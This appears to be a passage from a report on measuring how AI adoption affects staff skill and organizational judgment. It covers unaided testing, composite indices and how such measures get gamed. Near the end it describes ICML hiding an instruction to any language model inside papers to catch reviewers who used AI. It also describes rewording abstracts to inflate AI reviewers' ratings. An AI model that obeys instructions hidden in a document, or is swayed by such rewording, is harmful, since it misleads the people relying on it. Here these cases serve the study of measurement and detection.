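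To detect lost skill, the bank compares officers' unaided scores with their scores from before they had the AI. It can then have some officers work without the AI for a few months, as the Norwegian doctors did. If their scores soon recover, they were probably out of practice, and regular unaided work may be enough.

Junior officers have no earlier score. If the bank kept previous recruits' results on the same old files, it can compare the junior officers with recruits who had been in the job for the same length of time. Otherwise it can train a random half of its new staff without AI for their first few months and test everyone at the end of the year. Training with AI is not necessarily worse. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies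 than those trained conventionally, but the study had only six doctors.

An exam without AI can also identify juniors who learned little from their AI-assisted work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that does not enforce a ban on AI. Ordinary users whose practice followed a pattern associated with reliance on AI improved more slowly, but users who had qualified for elite contests that prohibit AI showed no such link. The data cannot show that AI caused the slower improvement. The researchers think that qualification screens out people who use AI as a substitute for practice. If they are right, a bank that required an unaided assessment before promotion would notice the missing skill earlier.

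Lost willingness to try is the easiest loss to overlook, because skipped and wrong answers both lower the score. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured it by letting people skip questions. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some of them with GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

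| AI group / control group | Fractions, 305 people | Fractions, 585 people | Reading, 168 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Skipped | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |
| Solved, among questions they attempted | 71% / 83% | 79% / 83% | 83% / 90% |

In each experiment, the AI group skipped more questions and did worse on the ones it attempted, although the difference in skipping was not significant in the larger fractions experiment. If the AI group had skipped as few questions as the control group, and had solved the additional questions at the same rate as the ones it attempted, the gap in solved questions would have been about two fifths smaller in each experiment. Skipping probably explains less of the gap than that, since people tend to skip the questions they find hardest.

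The first fractions experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but some in the AI group could pass that check by using the AI. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap in solved questions fell from 17 points to 6. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and then removed it, so that something disappeared from both groups' screens. An organization can reduce the disruption of losing the AI by letting staff do a few unscored cases without it before the test begins.

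Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so they had little reason to persist. A bank could measure how much effort matters by offering a random half of its officers a bonus for correct unaided decisions. If the bonus restores those officers' old scores, they still have the skill.

### Reading the two scores

Once an organization has scores with and without the AI, it can compare the changes in both since the AI arrived.

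| With the AI | Without the AI | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Staff are learning from the AI, or the cases have become easier |
| Up | Flat | The AI is a useful tool |
| Up | Down | Staff are becoming dependent on the AI |
| Flat | Down | The AI is replacing skill without improving the work |
| Down | Down | The cases or working conditions have become harder, or the AI is doing harm |

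The gap between people's scores with and without the AI measures their dependence on it, but a growing gap doesn't always mean they are losing skill. If the bank's officers score 80 percent alone and 92 percent with the AI, the gap is 12 points. A better model might widen it to 15 without any officer getting worse. If instead the officers' unaided score falls to 70 percent while their score with the AI stays at 92, the gap widens to 22 because they have lost skill.

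How much the loss matters depends on how often the AI is absent or wrong. The bank's officers originally scored 80 percent, and its average accuracy would fall below that only if they had to work without the AI on more than 55 percent of files. The bank can also postpone most loans during an outage, but an emergency department can't postpone treating its patients, so even a rare outage could be serious there.

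Wrong AI answers are a greater danger than outages because they may go unnoticed. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI advice. *Can You Measure Judgment?*, from People Managing People, describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton in which a correct AI raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, and a faulty one lowered it by 15. The bank should therefore look at its officers' unaided scores on the kinds of file the AI tends to get wrong, where a decline would do the most harm.

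### Who is doing it

Few organizations seem to test their staff this way. In a 2026 survey of 70 senior leaders by the consulting firm BCG, half said skills were already eroding in their organizations, but only one in ten had an organization-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to address the erosion, according to People Managing People.

The same article describes two companies that have introduced work without AI. Shell has junior staff frame a problem, test assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI. An Indian bank holds a working session without AI in every department on the first Friday of each month. The article notes that these are practice rather than measurement. Shell could turn its exercise into a baseline by having reviewers score the first analyses and keeping the scores. The Indian bank would also need to choose the cases at random, because staff who know the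 date can put off difficult work until after the session.

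## Reading the measures together

An organization that scores its forecasts, plants errors in its AI's output and tests its staff without the AI may find that some results improve while others get worse. A board would probably prefer a single number. The organization could produce one by averaging the percentage changes in the results, but what the average means depends on how the measures relate to one another.

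### One quality or several

*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* explains the two possible relationships with the help of two health questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep. Depression tends to cause all these symptoms, so the answers rise and fall together. Statisticians call such measures reflective:

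measure = strength of its link to the quality × underlying quality + error

The EQ-5D asks about five aspects of health, including mobility, pain and anxiety. A cheerful person with a broken leg does badly on mobility and well on anxiety, and neither answer is a mistake. Measures like these are formative, because together they make up the score:

index = w₁ × first measure + w₂ × second measure + …

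Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. Weights matter little for reflective measures, which all estimate the same thing. But Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that changing the list of formative measures or their weights changes what the score means. Kruasom adds that formative measures need not correlate, so a low Cronbach's alpha is no reason to drop one. A high correlation doesn't prove that measures reflect one quality, since questions with similar wording tend to get similar answers.

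Epistemic health is mostly formative, because an organization can do well on one part of it and badly on another. AI adds another reason for the parts to diverge. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, answered first alone and then with a language model. The highest correlation it found between people's ability without AI and their ability with it was 0.64, which leaves about 60 percent of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. The study compared people and did not follow them over time, but it gives little reason to expect an organization's scores with and without AI to move together.

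### One agency, three headlines

Suppose a government agency has used AI for two years and has the following results.

| Measure | At the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score with the AI (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 15% better |
| Spread among people judging the same case | 100 | 60 | 40% less |
| Dissent rate | 10% | 7% | 30% lower |
| Planted errors caught | 70% | 45% | 36% lower |
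| Brier score without the AI | 0.20 | 0.23 | 15% worse |

If the agency treats less spread as a gain and less dissent as a loss, and gives all five measures the same weight, its index is

(15 + 40 − 30 − 36 − 15) ÷ 5 ≈ −5%

Other rules give other results.

| Rule | Index | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Every measure counts once | −5% | Judgment slips slightly |
| Forecasts made with the AI count three times | +1% | Judgment holds steady |
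| Less spread counts as a loss | −21% | Judgment declines sharply |

Each rule has a reasonable defence. Officials act on the forecasts that analysts make with the AI, so these arguably deserve more weight. Losing spread could be harmful if the agency averages several analysts' opinions. The data are not enough to determine which rule is right, because the rules reflect different views of what the agency should value.

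Choices that look purely technical matter as much. The share of planted errors that staff caught fell by 36 percent, but the share they missed rose by 83 percent, from 30 to 55 percent. An index that used the share missed would show −15 percent instead of −5. If the agency makes 200 decisions a year, the lower dissent rate means 14 objections instead of 20, a difference that could easily be luck. Without the dissent rate, the equally weighted index becomes +1 percent.

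The result also depends on which tests the agency ran. If it had never planted errors or withheld the AI, it would have only the first three measures, which average +8 percent, and it would look healthier because it had run fewer tests.

### What hospital ratings reveal about weights

Hospital ratings have the same problem on a large scale. In *The problem with composite indicators* (2018), Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos warn that different weights might give a hospital almost any rank, and point out that equal weights need justifying too.

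The US government publishes star ratings to help patients choose a hospital. The ratings combine 49 measures in five groups, such as mortality and patient experience. In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (2022), Barclay and colleagues tested the ratings by recalculating them for 3,339 hospitals using reasonable alternative methods.

| Change in method | Hospitals whose star rating changed |
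|---|---|
| Equal weights for the five groups | 24.5% |
| Different grouping of the measures | 31.9% |
| Different way of putting measures on a common scale | 55.4% |
| All three varied at once, on average | 51.8% |

Most hospitals whose ratings changed moved by only one star, so the ratings can probably still separate the best hospitals from the worst. Other composite scores may depend less on the method used. The review *Composite measures of quality of health care* reports that rankings depended heavily on the method in some studies but were very similar across methods in others.

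Barclay and colleagues (2018) cite simulations in which about 30 percent of American hospitals would change star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. An agency that reports an index should therefore give its margin of error and recalculate the index with several plausible sets of weights to see whether the result changes.

An agency would mostly compare its index with its own earlier results, which only works if each part keeps measuring the same thing. Xu and Hernández-Perlines (2026), in *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, examined an index that counts digital terms in the annual reports of 5,267 Chinese companies. Its estimated change between two periods ranged from −0.07 to +2.41 standard deviations, depending on which parts they assumed had stayed comparable. Even among the three versions that fitted the data acceptably,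 the estimates differed by a factor of eight. AI could cause the same problem in an index of epistemic health, because a forecast score that used to measure analysts now measures analysts and a tool.

### Measures that combine naturally

Some of the agency's results can be combined without arbitrary weights. The number of AI mistakes that get past the staff is

AI answers × share that are wrong × share of errors that staff miss

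Suppose the AI was wrong in 100 of every 1,000 answers when the agency bought it, and staff caught 70 percent of those errors, so 30 got through. Staff now miss 55 percent of errors, so fewer get through than before only if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 55 of every 1,000 answers. If it is now wrong in 30, staff miss about 17, and the agency is safer even though its staff are less vigilant. This assumes that staff catch real errors about as often as planted ones.

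The agency's two forecast scores can be weighted by how often it has to work without the AI, as with the bank's accuracy scores. The average score is better than the original 0.20 unless the agency has to make more than half of its forecasts without the AI.

Calculations like these are narrower than an index, but people can check their assumptions. A manager who doubts the result can check how often the AI fails, whereas nobody can look up the correct weight for dissent in an index. Neither calculation includes the damage from a rare error that the whole agency makes together, so the agency still needs to look at the other measures.

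### Erosion or healthy reliance

Looking for a pattern across the measures is more useful than averaging them. An organization's results improve under both erosion and healthy reliance. Under erosion, its people lose the ability to reach or check those results, while under healthy reliance the organization can still find the AI's mistakes. The first four rows of the table are the most important.

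| Measure | Erosion | Healthy reliance | Delay | Cost | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI | Up | Up | Until outcomes are known | Low | Better staff or a better tool |
| Accuracy without the AI | Down | Steady | Weeks on old cases, longer on new ones | High | Lost skill, less effort or harder cases |
| Planted errors caught | Down | Steady or up | Up to a year to plant enough | Medium | Planted errors may not resemble real ones |
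| Staff errors that match the AI's | Up | Steady | Until outcomes are known | Low if the software saves the AI's answers | Hard cases mislead both |
| Spread among judges | Down, around the AI's answer even when it is wrong | Down, around the truth | Weeks | Medium | Less noise or more copying |
| Objections to proposals that turn out badly | Down | Steady | Months or years | Low | Staff noticed less or said less |
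| Share of the AI's work that people review | Down, though errors remain common | Down, as errors become rare | Days | Low | Carelessness or justified trust |

Accuracy with the AI improves in both patterns, so it can't distinguish them. Yet Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy was the most common measure in the experiments they reviewed. The measures that separate the patterns best take more work, because the organization has to withhold the AI, plant errors or save the AI's answers.

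The invented agency shows the first three signs of erosion. To check for the fourth, it could compare the analysts' first judgments with their final forecasts on the questions the AI got badly wrong. If only the final forecasts were also badly wrong, the case for erosion is strong. If the first judgments were too, the questions may simply be hard, or the analysts may have absorbed the AI's way of thinking. Only a comparison with forecasts from before they had the AI could distinguish these two explanations.

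How people use the AI can change this fourth sign. In an older dataset that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. In the main study, people could talk with the model, and they improved even on questions it couldn't solve by itself. An agency's analysts who question a chatbot may therefore copy its errors less readily than people who see only its verdict.

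Mixed results are also possible. If staff do worse without the AI but still catch planted errors, the organization may have lost a skill it can do without. If staff do as well as ever without the AI but catch fewer planted errors, they have probably stopped checking carefully, and changing their workload may help more than training.

The last row of the table matters most for AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes recording what happens to each piece of an agent's work, such as whether a person reviewed it, rejected it or never looked at it. It describes a high rate of unreviewed work combined with falling review rates as "rubber-stamping". Counting how often people use the agent would miss this pattern. But review rates should also fall if an agent becomes more reliable. A company could tell which explanation applies by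 having someone check a random sample of the unreviewed work.

### Frameworks on offer

No index of an organization's epistemic health appears to have been validated against later outcomes. The closest instrument with published tests is a questionnaire about leaders. *Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026) uses three statements to measure each of 36 behaviours, including adjusting reliance on AI to the situation, questioning its assumptions and making it safe to disagree with its output. Akben and Coyne developed the questionnaire on one group of leaders and tested it on 601 others. The scores helped explain outcomes such as decision speed and the performance of teams that use AI, even after accounting for existing scales.

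Akben and Coyne measured behaviour and outcomes at the same time, so a successful team may make its leader look good. They also did not test whether anyone's judgments were correct. An organization could use the questionnaire to learn whether its managers invite objections, but it would still need to plant errors to learn whether staff notice mistakes.

The "Heeding Index" comes closest to the single number a board might want. According to Corporate Board Member's *The Metric Your Board Should Be Asking For*, it combines 180 questions into six scores and an overall score for whether staff defer to AI or weigh its output against their own judgment. The index's developer, who wrote the article, says the first pilots are running but reports no results. The six scores cover curiosity, creativity, critical thinking, communication, collaboration and practical wisdom. These might well differ, so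 the overall score would depend on how the developer weights them.

Judgment Assurance, a framework for documenting human decisions, measures something narrower. Its working paper, *Judgment Assurance* (2026), recommends that organizations record, when a decision is made, why a person followed, changed or rejected an AI's output. According to *Judgment Assurance*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the framework includes a questionnaire and a scale from 0 to 4 for how well an organization can reconstruct its decisions. The entry lists no use cases, and the OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue. In *Judgment Assurance Framework (JA)*, a post on a European Commission website, the developer invites organizations to try the framework.

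A high score on that scale would mean that the reasons for a decision are on file, but those reasons could be bad. An auditor who later learns the outcomes could still use the records to work out how often staff were right to reject the AI's advice.

Other frameworks list precautions. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists 119 measures, eight of which aim to limit over-reliance and loss of skill. These include specifying when staff must question the AI, avoiding interfaces that encourage automatic approval, and periodically reassessing how much people rely on it. Prégent and Grinbaum tried out the collection in training sessions and present it as an aid to discussion. It contains no scores, and nobody has tested whether organizations that follow it make fewer mistakes. An organization could adopt all eight measures and still not know whether its staff have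 kept their skills.

Hill, whose model of executive judgment appeared in September 2026, proposes four parts of good governance: setting limits on the use of AI, challenging how it frames a problem, matching reliance to evidence, and making sure whoever approves a decision can explain it. Hill treats these as formative, claims no validated scale, and leaves the theory's predictions for others to test. Hill recommends observing what people do, for example by comparing successive versions of the same recommendation, instead of using a questionnaire.

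A company could turn that suggestion into a simple measure. Suppose the analysts' original papers for ten decisions contain 40 important qualifications, such as "this works only if the supplier stays in business". Perhaps 24 of them (60 percent) reach the board's papers, and the directors can recall 10 (25 percent) when asked. Comparing these percentages between decisions that used AI summaries and decisions that used human ones would show whether AI makes the loss worse. Ideally, two people would identify the qualifications separately, since they may disagree about which ones are important.

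To validate any of these frameworks, researchers would need scores from many organizations and a record of what happened to them afterwards. If the true correlation between a score and later mistakes were 0.3, a study would need about 85 organizations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A large bank could compare its own branches instead. Either way, researchers would have to collect the scores before the mistakes came to light. Hill warns that failing decisions may attract more oversight, so the most closely supervised organizations could appear to have the worst judgment.

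## How the measures can be gamed

People have little reason to distort an organization's scores if it collects them before any mistakes come to light. That changes when a bonus, a promotion or a department's budget depends on the result. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, and it doesn't have to involve lying. An analyst who forecasts only easy events breaks no rule, but the unit's score then reflects the choice of questions more than the forecasters' skill.

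### Why rewards weaken a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell's similar law says that the more a public statistic influences decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes the best-known version of the idea, Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

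Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. The examples in the table are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores contain the most luck | The bank promotes the officer with the best unaided score, who was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The measure tracks quality only within its usual range | A little more dissent improves decisions, but constant dissent paralyses the committee |
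| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change what it used to reflect | Good reasoners list alternatives, so the bank makes everyone list them, and nobody reasons better |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own act on the measure | The bank pays officers for each AI mistake they catch, so they feed the AI incomplete files |

Luck can affect scores a lot even if everybody is honest. Suppose the bank's officers are right on 80 percent of files on average, their true skill varies from officer to officer with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each decides 30 files without the AI. An officer who gets 28 right scores 93 percent, but the best estimate of that officer's skill is only about 84 percent.

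The officers who feed the AI incomplete files are producing what economists call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred the snakes to collect it.

Optimizing a flawed measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Extreme gaps make harm more likely. For example, adding easy questions to a list of forecasts wastes a little time, but rejecting an AI's correct diagnoses to meet a quota could kill a patient.

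Rewards can also do harm when nobody games the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides attention between several tasks and cares only about the total effort. Suppose an analyst makes forecasts, which the agency can score, and checks colleagues' drafts, which it cannot. If the agency pays for forecast scores, each hour on a colleague's draft costs the analyst money, and in the simplest version of the model the checking stops altogether. If the checking is essential, the best contract may be a fixed salary, even though the agency could measure the forecasts accurately. (The model assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.)

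Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. An agency could pay a small forecasting team partly by its scores and keep the people who check drafts on a fixed salary. This would be hard to arrange where the same thinking produces both the forecast and the criticism.

### Forecast scores

Suppose a unit makes 100 hard forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.20. It then adds 100 questions with obvious answers, gives the right answer with 90 percent confidence, and scores 0.01 on each. Its average falls to 0.105, although its forecasting hasn't improved. Splitting the score into its three terms may not reveal the added easy questions, because discrimination also improves if they include both obvious yeses and obvious noes.

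A manager can game a measure that rewards only calibration. If 30 percent of a company's projects run late, the manager can forecast a 30 percent chance of delay for every project. As long as the rate holds, the forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, but they won't show which projects are more likely to be late.

The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe, but only if they care about their own average score. If they care about beating their colleagues, they may do better by misstating their beliefs. Suppose ten analysts all think a merger has a 70 percent chance of happening, and the best score wins a promotion. If all ten say 70 percent, each has a 10 percent chance of promotion. An analyst who says 100 percent instead wins whenever the merger happens, which raises the chance of promotion to 70 percent but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

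A forecaster competing against nine honest colleagues would win just as often by saying 75 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. But if the others work this out, each has to exaggerate more to stay ahead, and the forecasts drift towards certainty. Scoring hundreds of questions reduces the temptation to exaggerate because luck matters less, but few organizations score that many before they promote someone.

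People can also game forecast scores through timing. A forecaster can wait until the answer is nearly known, though a common deadline prevents this. A sales manager can delay an order until next quarter so that revenue matches the forecast, which improves the score but slightly harms the business.

### Objections, overrides and tests

A chair can raise the dissent rate by asking a colleague to object to something. Whoever wrote the proposal can even leave a small flaw in it for the colleague to find, so that the minutes record an objection that improved the decision. A chair can lower the rate by settling disagreements before the meeting, which members may prefer anyway if the organization publishes its discussions.

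A reviewer with a quota of overrides can meet it by rejecting answers at random, as Omar did, or by making trivial changes, such as cutting a recommended loan from $50,000 to $49,900. A reviewer who must enter a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can get one from another chatbot on a phone. If the two answers match, the record will wrongly show independent agreement.

People can game measures of agreement in either direction. Participants in a noise audit can shrink the spread of their answers by comparing them or by asking the same model. Analysts told to be more independent can add random amounts to their forecasts, which lowers the correlation between their errors but makes the forecasts less accurate on average.

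Planted errors stop working if staff can recognise them, for example because they all involve clients nobody has heard of. Someone who knows which errors were planted may also tell staff, particularly a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to questions on a state test to improve her own performance rating.

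A very high catch rate for planted errors can be a warning sign, because those errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. A team that catches 95 percent of planted errors may be excellent, but the organization should recheck some of its ordinary work to see whether the team catches real errors as often.

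Teams can use AI to write the text that rubrics reward. Even without AI, padding can raise the scores human graders give. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Surveys are even easier to game, because a manager can ask the team to answer generously and a chatbot can write the comments.

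### Banks that estimate their own risk

The best evidence that institutions skew their own estimates comes from banking. Under rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, large banks estimate their possible trading losses. The estimate, called value at risk, is a loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators multiply a ten-day version by at least 3 to set how much capital the bank needs to cover trading losses, so a lower estimate saves the bank money.

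To discourage low estimates, regulators count exceptions, the days on which a bank's losses exceeded its estimate. Up to four exceptions in a year put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions, to a maximum of 4.

A bank that cheats by slightly understating its risk has a good chance of getting away with it. In a year of 250 trading days, an honest bank has about an 89 percent chance of staying in the green zone. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 12 percent too little risk doubles its expected exceptions from 2.5 to 5, but it still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone.

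Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close to the 0.63 that accurate estimates would produce, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would have called the banks well calibrated.

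The crisis surprised honest banks too, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Low estimates most benefit banks that are short of capital. A riskier bank should report a higher estimate, so its exceptions should still come on one day in a hundred.

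Begley and colleagues tested whether the weaker banks just had worse risk models by comparing banks on either side of the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone has already incurred much of the extra cost and scrutiny, so it has less to lose from under-reporting. Banks just above the border had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the quality of their models is unlikely to have changed so sharply at that point. This evidence is a pattern across banks, however, and doesn't identify any bank that deliberately altered its figures.

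Under-reporting was also worse when the whole financial system was under stress, so the estimates were least informative when regulators most needed them. Changing the formula may not help if the bank still supplies the number. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found 50 percent more under-reporting after a change in American rules meant to capture trading risk better, while the banks' reported risk fell by 35 percent.

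### Reviewers who had to work without AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026, in effect ran a large unaided test that year by barring some of its reviewers from any use of language models. To catch violations, the organizers hid an instruction in each paper these reviewers received, for any model given the paper to include two phrases, drawn from about 170,000, in its answer. The chance of even one false match in roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000.

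Many of the reviewers had also submitted papers. The organizers caught 398 of these reviewers ignoring the ban and rejected 497 of their papers. Kim and colleagues used two other methods to estimate how many reviewers ignored the ban, and the three results are very different.

| Method | Result among reviewers barred from using AI |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Caught 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI |
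| AI-text detector, on a sample | Classified about 48% of reviews as at least partly AI-written |

The hidden phrases catch only people who upload the whole paper and copy the output carelessly. A manager relying on them alone would have reported 98.5 percent compliance. Among reviewers who were allowed some AI help, 91.5 percent reported using it, but the phrases appeared in only 2.9 percent of their reviews. The survey probably undercounts violations as well, since it excluded reviewers the organizers had caught and relied on the others to admit a violation. The detector may overcount, because such tools often classify human writing as AI-written if the author used a model to polish it.

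The ban barely affected ICML's decisions. Among papers that the organizers assigned at random, reviewers gave an average score of 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 when limited AI use was possible, and acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 percent. The secret use of AI may therefore have done little harm to the papers, but because of it, ICML could not have used the reviews to measure how well its reviewers judge without AI.

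The ban had some effect. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, the detector classified 48 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent without it. An organization that asks staff to work without AI at their own desks can expect only some to comply, and will not know which. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, which Kim and colleagues cite, over half of employees said they had concealed their use of AI.

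Figures from another conference, ICLR 2026, are similar. Pangram, which makes the detector, classified 21 percent of the conference's reviews, or 15,899, as entirely AI-generated, and more than half as showing some AI involvement. The entirely AI-generated reviews gave papers an average of 4.4 points, compared with 4.1 for human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The difference could come from lenient models, or from reviewers who would have been inattentive even without AI.

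### Two hundred queries a month

Some companies have rewarded staff for using AI, and staff have responded by using it for no real purpose. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company whose employees had mostly ignored its AI assistant. In March 2025 the company ordered about 5,000 of them to submit at least 200 queries a month each, with a fine for repeatedly falling short.

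The order raised the share of people who had ever used the tool from 15 percent to 59 percent in three months. But 12 percent of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Queries surged in the last days of each month, and 31 percent repeated the employee's earlier questions or had nothing to do with work.

The company then halved the target, but branches made the change at different times and some never did, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the old and new targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30 percent, and junk queries made up about 90 percent of the reduction. The number of useful queries did not change significantly. Sales staff, the only group with individual results, sold 7 percent more, though they came from only eight branches.

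Similar habits have spread in American technology companies under the name "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of words, by which suppliers measure AI use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of its employees' AI use and that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped use. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that by October Amazon was warning engineers not to treat such figures as performance targets. A company that used these counts to judge how well its staff work with AI would mostly have been measuring their response to targets.

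### Which measures are easiest to game

The table lists the measures from easiest to hardest to game, based on a judgment of how much work and access each trick requires.

| Measure | Likely trick | Who can do it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Give the answers managers want | Anyone | Compare answers with secret ballots and logs |
| Dissent rate | Stage an objection | The chair and one colleague | Check whether objections change important decisions |
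| Override rate | Reject answers at random | Any reviewer | Recheck the overrides and look for rates just above the quota |
| Written reasoning | Have an AI write to the rubric | Any writer | Question the writer without notes |
| Spread among judges | Confer, or ask the same model | Any two participants | Repeat some cases under supervision |
| Brier score, own questions | Add easy questions | Whoever chooses the questions | Compare each forecast with a benchmark |
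| Unaided score, no supervision | Use AI secretly | Anyone taking the test | Retest a random few under supervision |
| Planted errors caught | Obtain the list | Someone with access to it | Compare with errors found by rechecking real work |
| Brier score, outsiders' questions | Influence the outcome | Managers with power over events | Review outcomes that match a forecast suspiciously well |
| Unaided score, supervised | Do badly in the first test to show progress later | Anyone, but only at the start | Compare the first score with earlier work |

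Organizations already collect most of the measures near the top. Supervised tests and questions from outsiders are much harder to game, but they cost money.

### Defences and their weaknesses

Somebody outside the department can choose the forecasting questions, keep the list of planted errors and record the outcomes. This prevents padding and makes leaks less likely. ICML went further by putting different phrases in each paper, so that one reviewer could not tell another which words to delete. But an outsider knows less about the business and may ask questions that don't matter to it, and a consultant who wants the contract renewed may prefer easy ones. Outsiders also have to control every part of the measure. Bank regulators, for example, wrote the rules and counted the exceptions but left the estimate itself to the banks.

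Giving everyone the same questions also prevents padding and makes comparisons between units fairer, but people will then study the topics on the list and neglect the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Writing new questions each year reduces this problem, though Manheim points out that people who know the usual type of question still have an advantage.

If analysts must choose their own questions, a benchmark can remove the reward for easy ones. Suppose the AI's saved forecasts score 0.22 on the 100 hard questions, where the unit scores 0.20, and both score 0.01 on the 100 easy ones. The unit leads by 0.02 on the hard questions and ties on the easy ones, so adding the easy questions halves its average lead. If the agency adds up the leads on each question instead of averaging them, the easy questions make no difference. Analysts could still pick subjects on which they know the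 AI is weak. That may be useful, but it would exaggerate their general skill.

Surprise tests are harder to prepare for. The ICML phrases caught hundreds of people, which is some evidence that hidden checks work against careless violators. Such checks presumably work less well every year, because reviewers who have heard of the trick can remove hidden text before uploading a paper. Manheim warns that secrecy can damage trust and erodes as people work out what is being measured. An organization can announce that it runs surprise tests without saying when, which is fairer and probably keeps most of the effect.

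Manheim also suggests using several measures, varying their weights at random, or choosing some of the weights after the period has ended. All three make any one trick less rewarding. But a score that nobody can predict may seem arbitrary, and it gives staff little guidance about what to improve. Using several measures also doesn't help if one trick defeats them all. For example, secret use of AI would improve an analyst's written reasoning, first judgments and unaided forecasts all at once. Changing the measures every year creates another problem, since an organization needs the same measure over many years to notice a decline. It could keep a few measures constant, attach no reward to them, and rotate the ones that staff compete on.

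Keeping the scores out of pay decisions reduces the motive to game them instead of blocking particular methods. The best evidence comes from the medical-device company, where weaker pressure eliminated mostly junk queries. However, the company only lowered the target, and 11 percent of active users then submitted exactly 100 queries. Limits can also turn into targets. Manheim cites the complaint that airlines responded to a legal maximum on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to it as they could.

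Removing rewards also reduces effort somewhat. Bloom and colleagues found that prize money made small firms' forecasts slightly more accurate. And a manager who has seen the scores can't easily forget them when deciding whom to promote. It may be better to report scores only for whole departments, and to pay people for taking the tests but not for their results. Even then, a department head's career may depend on the department's score.

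### Cheaper forgeries and cheaper checks

A reviewer who overrode fifty AI answers at random used to have to invent fifty reasons, but a language model can now write them in a minute, each specific to its file. Any system that asks staff to record why they accepted or rejected AI advice therefore collects weaker evidence than it would have a few years ago.

AI graders can be gamed too. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised the average rating from one AI reviewer by 1.31 points out of 10 and from another by 0.88. The rewording took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and it worked without knowing which model would review the paper. Both reviewers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini, were smaller models, so stronger ones may be harder to sway.

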